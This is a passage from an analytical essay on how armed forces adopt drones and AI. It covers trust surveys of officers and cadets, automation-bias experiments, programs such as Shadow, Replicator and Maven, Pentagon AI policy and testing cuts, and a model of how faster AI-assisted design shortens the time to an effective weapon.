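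Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included Predator and Reaper drone pilots, responded with strike records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They report that during the battle for Sirte, Libya, over 70 percent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk of injury, and some landed within 25 meters of them. Controllers were therefore using drones in much the same situation in which almost 90 percent of the survey's respondents preferred a crewed aircraft.

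The two findings are compatible. A controller may prefer a jet but call on a drone because no jet is available, or because the drone's small missile is less likely to hit friendly troops. Anderson and colleagues argue that drone strikes would have leveled off once more jets arrived if controllers had merely tolerated drones, but both kinds of strike increased. But the fighting was also moving into cities, where small missiles were more useful, so the increase in drone strikes can't be attributed to trust alone.

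Their criticism of the sample is stronger. The observers had no authority to clear a strike, and about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider also recruited respondents through other respondents, so the survey percentages may not represent controllers in general.

The survey provides some evidence on whether experience increases trust. On average, drones made up only 20 percent of the aircraft a respondent had controlled. Respondents above that average were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.31). Those who had more contact than average with drone crews were twice as likely to prefer drones, which is more suggestive but could also be chance (p = 0.11).

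### Officers and cadets judge AI-enabled weapons

Weapons that use AI may have no human pilot for soldiers on the ground to trust. Lushenko (2026) surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the country's future generals and admirals, for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Nearly a hundred gave usable answers in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a war against an equally strong enemy and rated their trust in it.

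Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved. This let him estimate each feature's effect separately. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust, which was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed two or fewer. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and it fell further when the autonomous system carried out strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1, and American regulation raised it by almost as much. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

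These results measure approval more than everyday use. The officers knew in advance how many people each technology would kill and save, which no commander knows before a battle. They were also judging a technology that Army forces used in the field, although Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions. The survey does help separate what engineers can improve from what they can't. Faster design might produce more precise weapons sooner, but governments would still have to write regulations, and commanders would still have to decide how much control to keep.

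In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that they trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. A new generation of officers might therefore adopt AI faster, but not necessarily more wisely. The comparison can't show whether the students will keep these views once they have served.

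Evidence from outside the United States is more descriptive. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 serving Finnish officers on general staff courses between 2023 and 2025. Most had ten to fifteen years of service. The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in decisions. Many said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had performed well in tests and they understood how it worked.

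By autumn 2025 most of the Finnish officers wanted to use AI as widely as possible and argued that limits would give the enemy an advantage. This fits Posen's idea that threats make forces more open to change. It contrasts with Lushenko's finding that a rival's adoption didn't affect trust, but the questions were different, and an officer can think AI necessary without trusting it. The Finnish shift may also reflect a different group of students rather than people changing their minds.

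### Too little trust and too much

A force can fail by rejecting a tool that works, which researchers call algorithm aversion, or by relying on one that doesn't, which they call automation bias. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air defense system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

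More trust is therefore useful only if the machine is reliable. To study what affects this kind of reliance, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on its wings and tail. Most then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer.

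The researchers varied whether the adviser was fully tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They also measured each person's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most.

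Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a mistake by people who know a little about AI and overestimate how well they understand it. This is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The curve also compares different people instead of following anyone as they learned, so it doesn't show that a short AI course would make a soldier too trusting.

People who got every practice question wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right. Skilled soldiers may therefore be better able to notice the AI's mistakes, but also more likely to ignore its good advice.

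In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had military training but were not yet officers. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
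| General trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from a fully tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The percentages for wrong and correct advice are shares of all the easier rounds analyzed. Considering only rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had finished testing, although this had no bearing on whether the advice was right in the experiment.

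Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task than the public, and they answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. Adjusting for practice scores helps account for the difference in skill but not the difference in timing.

The 44.4 percent rate of under-trust is less certain. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them. That comes to about 520 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis, and in many of them the AI should have agreed with the cadet. The rate may therefore include many cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it. The figure for wrong advice is more reliable,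 because a cadet could be misled only by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

### From stated trust to a unit's conduct

The cadets and the public had almost the same general trust in AI, but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Within the two groups, general beliefs about AI also did not reliably predict who would follow wrong advice. Attitude questionnaires may therefore do little to predict how someone will use a particular machine under time pressure.

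A unit's behavior is even harder to predict, because individual soldiers seldom choose their own equipment and methods. A commander can order a reluctant operator to use a system. Kahn and colleagues warn that a unit's standard procedures could also require careful operators to trust an AI program more than it deserves. Some units have left their drones behind, and a survey of trust can't show whether they did so out of distrust or because they lacked trained operators, batteries or time. Stated willingness is most useful when individuals have a real choice, as when a controller has both a jet and a drone overhead.

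Experience can raise or lower trust in AI. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declined as they saw it make errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation studies by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking the accurate one. Training would therefore have to include examples of the machine failing, even if it rarely fails in service.

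The surveys' findings on testing have the most bearing on doctrinal lag, because a record of reliable performance takes time to build. Both the Finnish officers and the cadets gave weight to testing. One of the American officers wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. If soldiers saw such a system identify 20 targets correctly in a row, they still couldn't be sure it met that standard, because a system that is right only 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of doing the same. They would need to see 59 correct identifications in a row to be 95 percent confident that it did.

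Engineers could run many of those trials quickly in simulations, but soldiers who wanted proof under realistic conditions would have to wait for exercises or combat. If a new design made different kinds of mistakes, the soldiers would have to start counting again. A force could avoid some of this delay by keeping the same target-recognition software when it changed the aircraft or missile, provided the new sensors didn't affect how well the software worked.

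## What armed forces have done with drones and AI since 2006

The US Army has flown drones alongside attack helicopters since 2006, so researchers can study how units have used them as well as what soldiers say about them. Steckler uses drones to study why AI may spread slowly through the American military. He interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities, and drew on his own service as an Army aviation officer. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups, from technical problems to human oversight. His account is unusually detailed because he saw one of the programs from the inside, but he was looking for barriers, so his examples can't show how often adoption goes well.

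### Apache helicopters and Shadow drones

In Iraq in 2006, the Army's 25th Combat Aviation Brigade teamed drones from Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters. Some of the drones carried weapons, while others watched the ground continuously or relayed radio messages over long distances. The task force kept upgrading its hardware and software, and chose aircraft according to the mission. A. T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 percent when they worked together. This is his own estimate, with no count of missions or definition of success.

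The Army tried to make such pairings permanent in 2014, when it began putting Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. It was retiring its old scout helicopter and needed a replacement. The Army already knew the Shadow, and the drone's manufacturer had made it possible for an Apache pilot to take control of it. The drone would find targets and mark them with a laser or similar device so the Apaches could fire from cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality."

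Infantry brigades had used the Shadow drone for years to gather intelligence. Jim Lollar, a former operator, said the brigades valued it but aviation units saw it as "just a liability." It took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls also fit poorly into the Apache cockpit, so busy crews had to look away from their own sensors to deal with faults.

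Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. One company commander explained that more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft were available. The Army still kept the program going until 2025, which Steckler estimates cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named his squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. Army publications were still praising the idea in 2024, months after the Army announced it would end the program.

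Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. Unlike the naval officials who rejected continuous-aim gunnery, the Army accepted the drone readily, but only in a role that kept the helicopter at the center. British cavalry regiments had taken up light tanks on similar terms. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, said the Army already had thousands of drones and that buying too many would take resources from crewed aircraft.

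The Shadow was a poor match for the Apache, so culture can't be the whole explanation. A drone that launched quickly, flew in bad weather and reduced the pilots' workload might have succeeded, and faster design could have produced one sooner, but the Army would first have had to ask for it. The Shadow was useful to infantry brigades, which suggests that its assigned role mattered as much as its age.

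### Replicator and a delayed software update

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while many expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason it did not produce thousands of drones on time. The initiative had no budget line of its own, so it relied on the services' money and had to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office then managed the Switchblade's airframe and another its munition. Replicator lacked the independence of the Polaris office. Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing, so better management alone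 might not have been enough.

Replicator's shortfall in drones is mainly evidence about purchasing and production. Its lack of new doctrine or organization is more direct evidence of doctrinal lag, since units received the drones without guidance on how to use them. If the factories had met the target, many more units would have had this problem.

The services have since begun to train more drone operators. The Army opened a three-week course for small drones in 2025 and runs it six times a year, and the Marine Corps has six courses lasting two to fifteen days. These courses are shorter than the three months that Ukrainian soldiers say an attack-drone pilot needs. American graduates will presumably have to learn much of the job in their units, but many of the units' training areas don't allow for routine flying and crashing.

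On Rosen's theory, the Army has also made a weak start on careers, because few people in its fighting units have a route to senior rank through drones. Its drone operators are enlisted soldiers with lower pay and lower education requirements than helicopter pilots. It has created a specialty for robotics technicians but will not assign them below brigade level, and its new career path for AI officers requires graduate-level education.

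Units can also receive software before they are ready to use it. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the decision to a lack of doctrine and training. He heard the story from a defense official and doesn't report how well the update worked. Waiting may have been sensible in the middle of a fight, especially if the crew had no chance to practice with the update.

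### Which barriers a war would remove

Steckler expects a total war against a rival such as China to weaken most of the eight barriers, but at different speeds.

| Barrier | Example | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
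| Cultural inertia | The Army used the Shadow to serve helicopter crews | Resistance at first, then change as losses mount |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' contracts | Much faster decisions |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | More production, but no quick substitute for missing parts |
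| Testing and evaluation | The Navy took six years to clear an uncrewed helicopter after its first flight | Faster testing, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without doctrine | Still slow, because so many units must change |
| Human oversight | Some pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps faster, but people still approve the use of force |

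The Navy signed a contract for the Fire Scout, the uncrewed helicopter in the table, in 2012, and it flew the next year. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, so the quick first flight saved little time overall. Testing alone didn't cause the wait, because engineers were still developing the aircraft during the six years of testing. The Navy grounded it for months after accidents in 2020 and decided in 2024 to give it up.

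Steckler's predictions about war are plausible, but the historical evidence is mixed. The United States set up a board to direct war production within weeks of Pearl Harbor. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, however, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine, and mine-resistant vehicles arrived years late despite urgent requests. Those wars did not threaten the survival of the United States, but even in Ukraine, where national survival was at stake, some leaders at first resisted small attack drones because they looked too crude. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame the Ukrainian leaders' doubts.

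These few programs can't show which barrier matters most, because each faced several at once. Even with its own budget, Replicator might have run short of parts. A better test would compare two similar forces that had the same drone but different attitudes. The Shadow comes close because infantry and aviation units both flew it, but they wanted it for different jobs. The public also hears most about programs that failed badly or worked in a war, so ordinary successes and secret programs are missing from the comparison.

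### Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

The American military's use of the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026 is the strongest evidence that AI can enter service quickly. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, helps staff find targets in large amounts of surveillance data. The Pentagon began developing it in 2017. For most of its history it used computer vision, which picks out objects in images, but it now also includes large language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

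A National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and that the pace of operations was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

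These figures describe how fast staff could process targets, and they come from people involved in the program. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or around 340 a day. If Maven could process 5,000 a day, the campaign was limited on most days by something other than finding targets, which could have been aircraft, munitions, approvals or the number of targets worth hitting. In that case, even faster targeting would have added little.

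Maven spread quickly partly because it fitted work that headquarters already did. American targeting doctrine requires staff to identify a target, estimate the harm to civilians, weigh that against the military need and get legal review before a commander approves a strike. Maven speeds up finding and ranking targets, but the same commander still approves the strike and the same kinds of aircraft carry it out. A single headquarters can adopt it by order, without converting hundreds of battalions or creating a new branch.

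Staff received Claude inside a system that had been in development for years, much as German tank crews received Czech tanks inside divisions that already existed. The language model's absorption time may therefore have been short, but the whole system took about nine years, counting from 2017, to reach this campaign.

It is unclear how well the staff used it. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the program can tell whether the gap has closed. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which leaves little time to notice a mistake.

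An American strike also hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Kane and Chaudhry put the death toll at 156, and Steckler puts it at more than 175. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a particular AI error. If so, the weakness was in how the military kept and shared information, and selecting targets faster would have made that weakness more dangerous.

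Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes but did not bring strategic success or change how the United States fights. In this campaign, therefore, the US military quickly adopted AI for a job it already did.

### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon wants to make quick adoption routine. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that future contracts should let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and that the ability to do this becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that also called for putting new models into use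 within about a month.

The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including those on testing, contracting, hiring and data sharing. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department will treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." The board can also refer disputes to the deputy secretary, so a small office that wants to try a new tool no longer has to argue alone with every part of the bureaucracy.

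The department can already give its personnel access to AI models quickly. A month before the strategy appeared, it launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer the models to all three million of them, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, it raised the number of companies authorized to supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

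Security authorization remains slow. Officials must certify that a system is secure before it can run on a government network. Kane and Chaudhry report that this can take 12 to 18 months, and that none of the decision-makers in a mid-2026 survey reported a time below six months. If a company releases a new model every three months and each needs a twelve-month review, the company will have released four more models by the time the department clears one. Congress has written continuous authorization into law, which would let officials monitor a changing system instead of reviewing it from scratch, but the services still often repeat each other's reviews.

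The Barrier Removal Board can drop a rule but can't create trained evaluators. An engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance, and the Pentagon's own computing centers need six to eighteen months for accreditation, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. Kane and Chaudhry think the department should give provisional security approval quickly but separately check whether a model does its job. This makes sense because a model can be safe for the network and still be bad at identifying tanks.

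The department planned to first demonstrate its priority AI projects in July 2026. As of August 18, according to Kane and Chaudhry, it had missed that deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. It had also not set up the protected testing environment, evaluation team or oversight committee for AI that Congress authorized in the 2026 defense act, though the deadlines for all three had passed.

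Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and both writers want Congress to fund independent testing, so they have a reason to stress the gaps. The Pentagon may also have kept some demonstrations secret. Still, the absence of those institutions is a matter of public law, and the authorization times fit Steckler's general account of slow integration.

The department's strategy calls for monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI. Like a count of tanks, these figures don't measure how well units use what they receive, so they could hide slow learning. For example, a headquarters could install every new model within 30 days while its soldiers are still learning to use an earlier one.

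Some critics think the military should be slow to reorganize around AI. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, points to the divisions that the Army designed for nuclear battlefields in the 1950s, which failed, and to Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and uncrewed formations that the Army pursued in the 2000s. The technology never matured, and the plan's cancellation cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, recommends using AI now in intelligence, logistics and administration, and experimenting in the field before changing doctrine or force structure.

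His examples are all revolutions that he thinks disappointed, so they can't show how often early reorganization succeeds. Germany also formed its armored divisions around machines that were still immature. But his advice is compatible with the success of Maven, which sped up intelligence work without a new kind of unit. It conflicts more with the 30-day rule, since a force that changes models every month has little time to learn how each one fails.

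### How large was the cut to the testing office?

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether the services test new weapons under realistic conditions. Published figures for the cut range from about half to 80 percent. Steckler puts it at nearly 74 percent of staff and 80 percent of the budget, and a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives similar figures.

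The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limits the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel, ends contractor support within seven days, and predicts savings of more than $300 million a year. It gives neither a percentage cut nor a starting headcount, so the size of the cut depends on which personnel are counted.

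| People or positions counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 | 30 in June 2025 | 66% |
| Authorized civilian positions, after some were restored | 89 | 45 in January 2026 | 49% |
| Staff and contractors together | About 194 to 294 | 46 | 76% to 84% |

The staff figures come from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), which counts one senior leader in addition to the 45 people in the order. The civilian position totals come from a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that the office also lost 100 to 200 contract staff. In the last row, all of them are assumed to have left.

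Senator Warren's office also cites GAO for a fall from 126 civilian positions to 30, but GAO's table adds up to only 89 before the cut. The safest description is that the cuts removed about half of the government staff and most or all of the contractors. The larger percentages are reasonable if they include contractors, who did much of the technical analysis.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had an interest in saying so, and GAO also found that the changes simplified some processes. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was useful but burdensome, and that reducing its scope might make sense.

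Less oversight could get a weapon to units sooner. But if soldiers then find the faults, as they did with the M-16, the time saved in testing may be lost to slower absorption. Less oversight could also weaken trust among soldiers who, like the Finnish officers and West Point cadets, give weight to testing. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had removed the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, so outsiders have less evidence for judging these effects.

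### Ukraine, Russia, China and NATO

Other countries have made different choices about speed and risk. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) compares Western forces, which put reliability, accuracy and legal compliance first, with Russia, which sends weapons into battle early and improves them there. He argues that China tries to combine advanced technology with quick fielding. He treats Ukraine separately because its methods depend on a war for survival and might not last in peacetime.

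Ruzic's main Russian example is the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. Each costs about $30,000 to $35,000. Trackers using public sources had recorded roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. When operators report a problem, such as too little range or a weak warhead, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Russia claims 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, but it has a reason to publicize hits and overlook misses.

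Ruzic unfairly compares this speed with Western programs that take five to ten years. Russian engineers were improving an existing drone, while the Western figure covers the time from first concept to deployment. Western forces can also change existing equipment quickly, and Ruzic himself describes German companies sending software updates to Ukraine in response to combat reports. He also cites Replicator as a model of rapid delivery, but it missed its target of 18 to 24 months.

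He argues that shortages make forces more lethal by pushing them toward weapons that are cheap and quick to improve. That may be part of the explanation, but Russia was also at war, which alone could have produced the same urgency. The United States had plenty of money when it put the LUCAS drone into combat in less than a year, so fast adoption doesn't require a shortage.

In Ukraine, private donors pay for urgent needs, the government program Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, and software developers work close to the units that use their products. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, although the strikes are still imprecise. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300 per drone.

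A pilot who already flies attack drones can use such a module without joining a new kind of unit. As with Maven, AI has spread by making an existing job easier, and it has not yet replaced the pilots. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, and even its groups of cooperating drones need at least one human operator.

The evidence on China is much thinner, and Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred his account from what outsiders can see. China deliberately routes civilian AI work into military use, and in March 2026 it showed a group of uncrewed boats patrolling and intercepting together off Zhuhai. In the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, Wang Ronghui has described a form of warfare that wears an enemy down through constant disruption. Ruzic takes this as a plan to exploit slow Western decision-making. The exercise and the article show that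 the equipment exists and that someone has an idea for using it, but not that ordinary Chinese units can fight that way. Soviet theorists also understood new weapons early but lacked the means to build them.

NATO members are learning mainly through Ukraine. In July 2025, Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their weapons at the front, and companies from several allied countries now do so. According to Ruzic, NATO is also starting to add lessons about drone swarms and AI-assisted decisions to its doctrine. Luke Pollard, the British minister for defense readiness, wants to cut purchasing times from six years to two. He said British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. But those drones went to Ukrainian units, so most of the soldiers who learned to fight with them were not British.

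## How much faster design would gain if doctrine and training kept their pace

Purchasing reforms like the one Pollard wants shorten the wait between a finished design and delivery. AI may also shorten design itself, but the public evidence is recent and comes mostly from organizations describing their own work.

### What AI has done for weapons design so far

The best-documented example is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle 11 feet tall that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several versions between October 2025 and March 2026, a job that normally takes about two years. In May they dropped a half-size version from a balloon.

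The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, explains the method in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks. Engineers gave a commercial AI model the specifications, and it produced thousands of options. A supercomputer ran simulations to narrow them down, the engineers refined the design with the model, and people made the final choice. A 3D printer then made the body in less than six days.

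NNSA (2026) reports that the work was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. The laboratory's figures, five months instead of two years, make it only about five times faster, so the agency and the laboratory must have used different baselines. Neither separates AI's contribution from that of the printer and the supercomputers. An industry team had also spent most of a year installing the model on a classified computer. If that took ten months, the first vehicle took 15 months in total, although later projects can use the same installation.

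Engineers can apparently also work quickly without AI. *Ursa Major, AFRL Show AM's Role in Future Deterrence*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, describes an experimental missile that was ready to fly eight months after the contract. The article emphasizes 3D printing and doesn't mention AI, though the engineers may have used it. The missile's engine had already run on a test stand in 2024, which gave the project a head start.

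Test vehicles are easier to build than weapons. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, engineers completed another flight test within about 18 months of funding, partly because the vehicle didn't have to resemble the final system. Aires Tide is a demonstrator that Sandia doesn't intend to put into production.

Companies make more dramatic claims, which are harder to check. GE Aerospace says its AI tool produces concepts for a hypersonic ramjet, an engine that uses its own forward speed to compress air, in seconds instead of weeks or months. But Military + Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design* explains that these are preliminary layouts for engineers to review. Northrop Grumman says AI has cut its spacecraft design cycles from years to hours, as Chomsky reports in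 *Northrop Grumman uses AI to cut spacecraft design time*.

None of this has yet shortened the average American weapons program. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, up from the previous year. Most of them began before these AI tools existed, so the average is little evidence of what the tools can do. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered a faster route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies. Much of their delay came from making the technology work, which takes physical testing as well as design.

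### The stage calculation

Let D be the years a force spends on design, P the years of production before first delivery, and A the absorption time. If the stages run one after another, the total time is D + P + A. If design becomes s times faster, the total falls to D/s + P + A, a saving of D × (1 − 1/s) years.

The table applies this to two hypothetical weapons. Both need five years of design and four of production. The first requires a force to reorganize, and the second fits existing units.

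| | Unfamiliar weapon | Familiar weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Design + production + absorption | 5 + 4 + 11 = 20 years | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 years |
| Total with design ten times faster | 15.5 years (22.5% less) | 5.5 years (45% less) |
| Total with instant design | 15 years (25% less) | 5 years (50% less) |
| Total with absorption halved and design unchanged | 14.5 years (27.5% less) | 9.5 years (5% less) |

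These numbers are illustrations, not averages. Eleven years is longer than Germany needed for its tank force and shorter than the US Navy needed to use several carriers together.

Halving the absorption time would save more than even instant design for the unfamiliar weapon, while faster design is much more valuable for the familiar one. Speeding up design more than tenfold adds little in either case, because only six months of design time remain to be cut.

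Tenfold faster design saves 4.5 years for each weapon. That is a smaller share of the total when absorption is slow, but a force that needs 15.5 years instead of 20 still has an effective weapon 4.5 years earlier, which may matter a great deal if its rival has not improved. The gain would disappear only if faster design made absorption 4.5 years longer, for instance because the new weapons were less familiar or had more faults for soldiers to discover.

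AI may also speed up only part of the design stage. Claims like GE's concern concepts and calculations. If that work takes one of the five years, and building and testing prototypes takes the other four, making only the first part ten times faster would save about 11 months, or 4.5 percent of the 20 years and 9 percent of the ten.

### When new designs arrive often

Faster design could also mean more frequent designs, and each new design may take a unit out of action while it retrains. If retraining takes r years and a new design arrives every T years, the unit is ready for a fraction 1 − r/T of the time. With six months of retraining, it is ready 90 percent of the time if designs arrive every five years, but only 50 percent if they arrive every year. Equipping and training together take about 16 months in the US Army's current cycle, so a unit that accepted a new design every year would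 never be ready.

New designs are presumably better, so the unit gains something for the time it loses. Suppose one unit keeps the same weapon for five years while another takes a new model every year. The first is ready for a total of 4.5 years and the second for 2.5. To make up for the lost time, the annual models would have to average 1.8 times the effectiveness of the first unit's weapon. If effectiveness rose by the same amount each year, each new model would have to add 40 percent of the original weapon's effectiveness.

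This assumes the old weapon stays as effective as it was when new. If enemy countermeasures halved its average effectiveness over the five years, the unit with annual models would do slightly better even if the new models were no better than the original had been when new. Frequent redesign is therefore more worthwhile in a contest like the drone war in Ukraine, where each side quickly counters the other's equipment.

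A force doesn't have to accept every design, and it can retrain its units at different times so that some are always ready. It can also limit how much each new design changes. If a new drone keeps the old controls and takes only a month to learn, a unit that gets a new model every year is ready 92 percent of the time.

### When the stages overlap

Armed forces can start learning before a weapon is delivered. The RAF practiced interceptions at Biggin Hill without radar, and German officers wrote about tank warfare when they had no tanks. If the force with the unfamiliar weapon could complete six of its eleven years of absorption during design and production, it would need 14 years in total instead of 20.

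Faster design would then save less than the first calculation suggests. Design and production would take only 4.5 years, but preparation would still take six. The total would be 11 years, a saving of three instead of 4.5, because the organization had been using the slow design period to prepare. It could recover the difference by starting to prepare before the engineers began, but it would then have to guess what they would build.

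How fast a force learns may also depend on how fast it can redesign a weapon. Crews often have to try a weapon before anyone knows what to change, as the US Navy found with its small carrier *Ranger*. Suppose a force needs four rounds of improvement, each with a year of redesign, six months of building and a year of trials. The process takes ten years, and making redesign ten times faster would cut it by 36 percent, to 6.4 years. A historian might have counted all ten years as absorption, which is a good reason not to treat the whole historical delay as organizational.

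The US Army deliberately creates this kind of overlap by delivering drones before their manuals are finished. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'*, Richard Creed, head of its doctrine office, says the Army can better decide what to write as units gain experience. The method depends on drones good enough to learn from. If early models are too unreliable or too different from later ones, soldiers may have to unlearn some of what they practiced.

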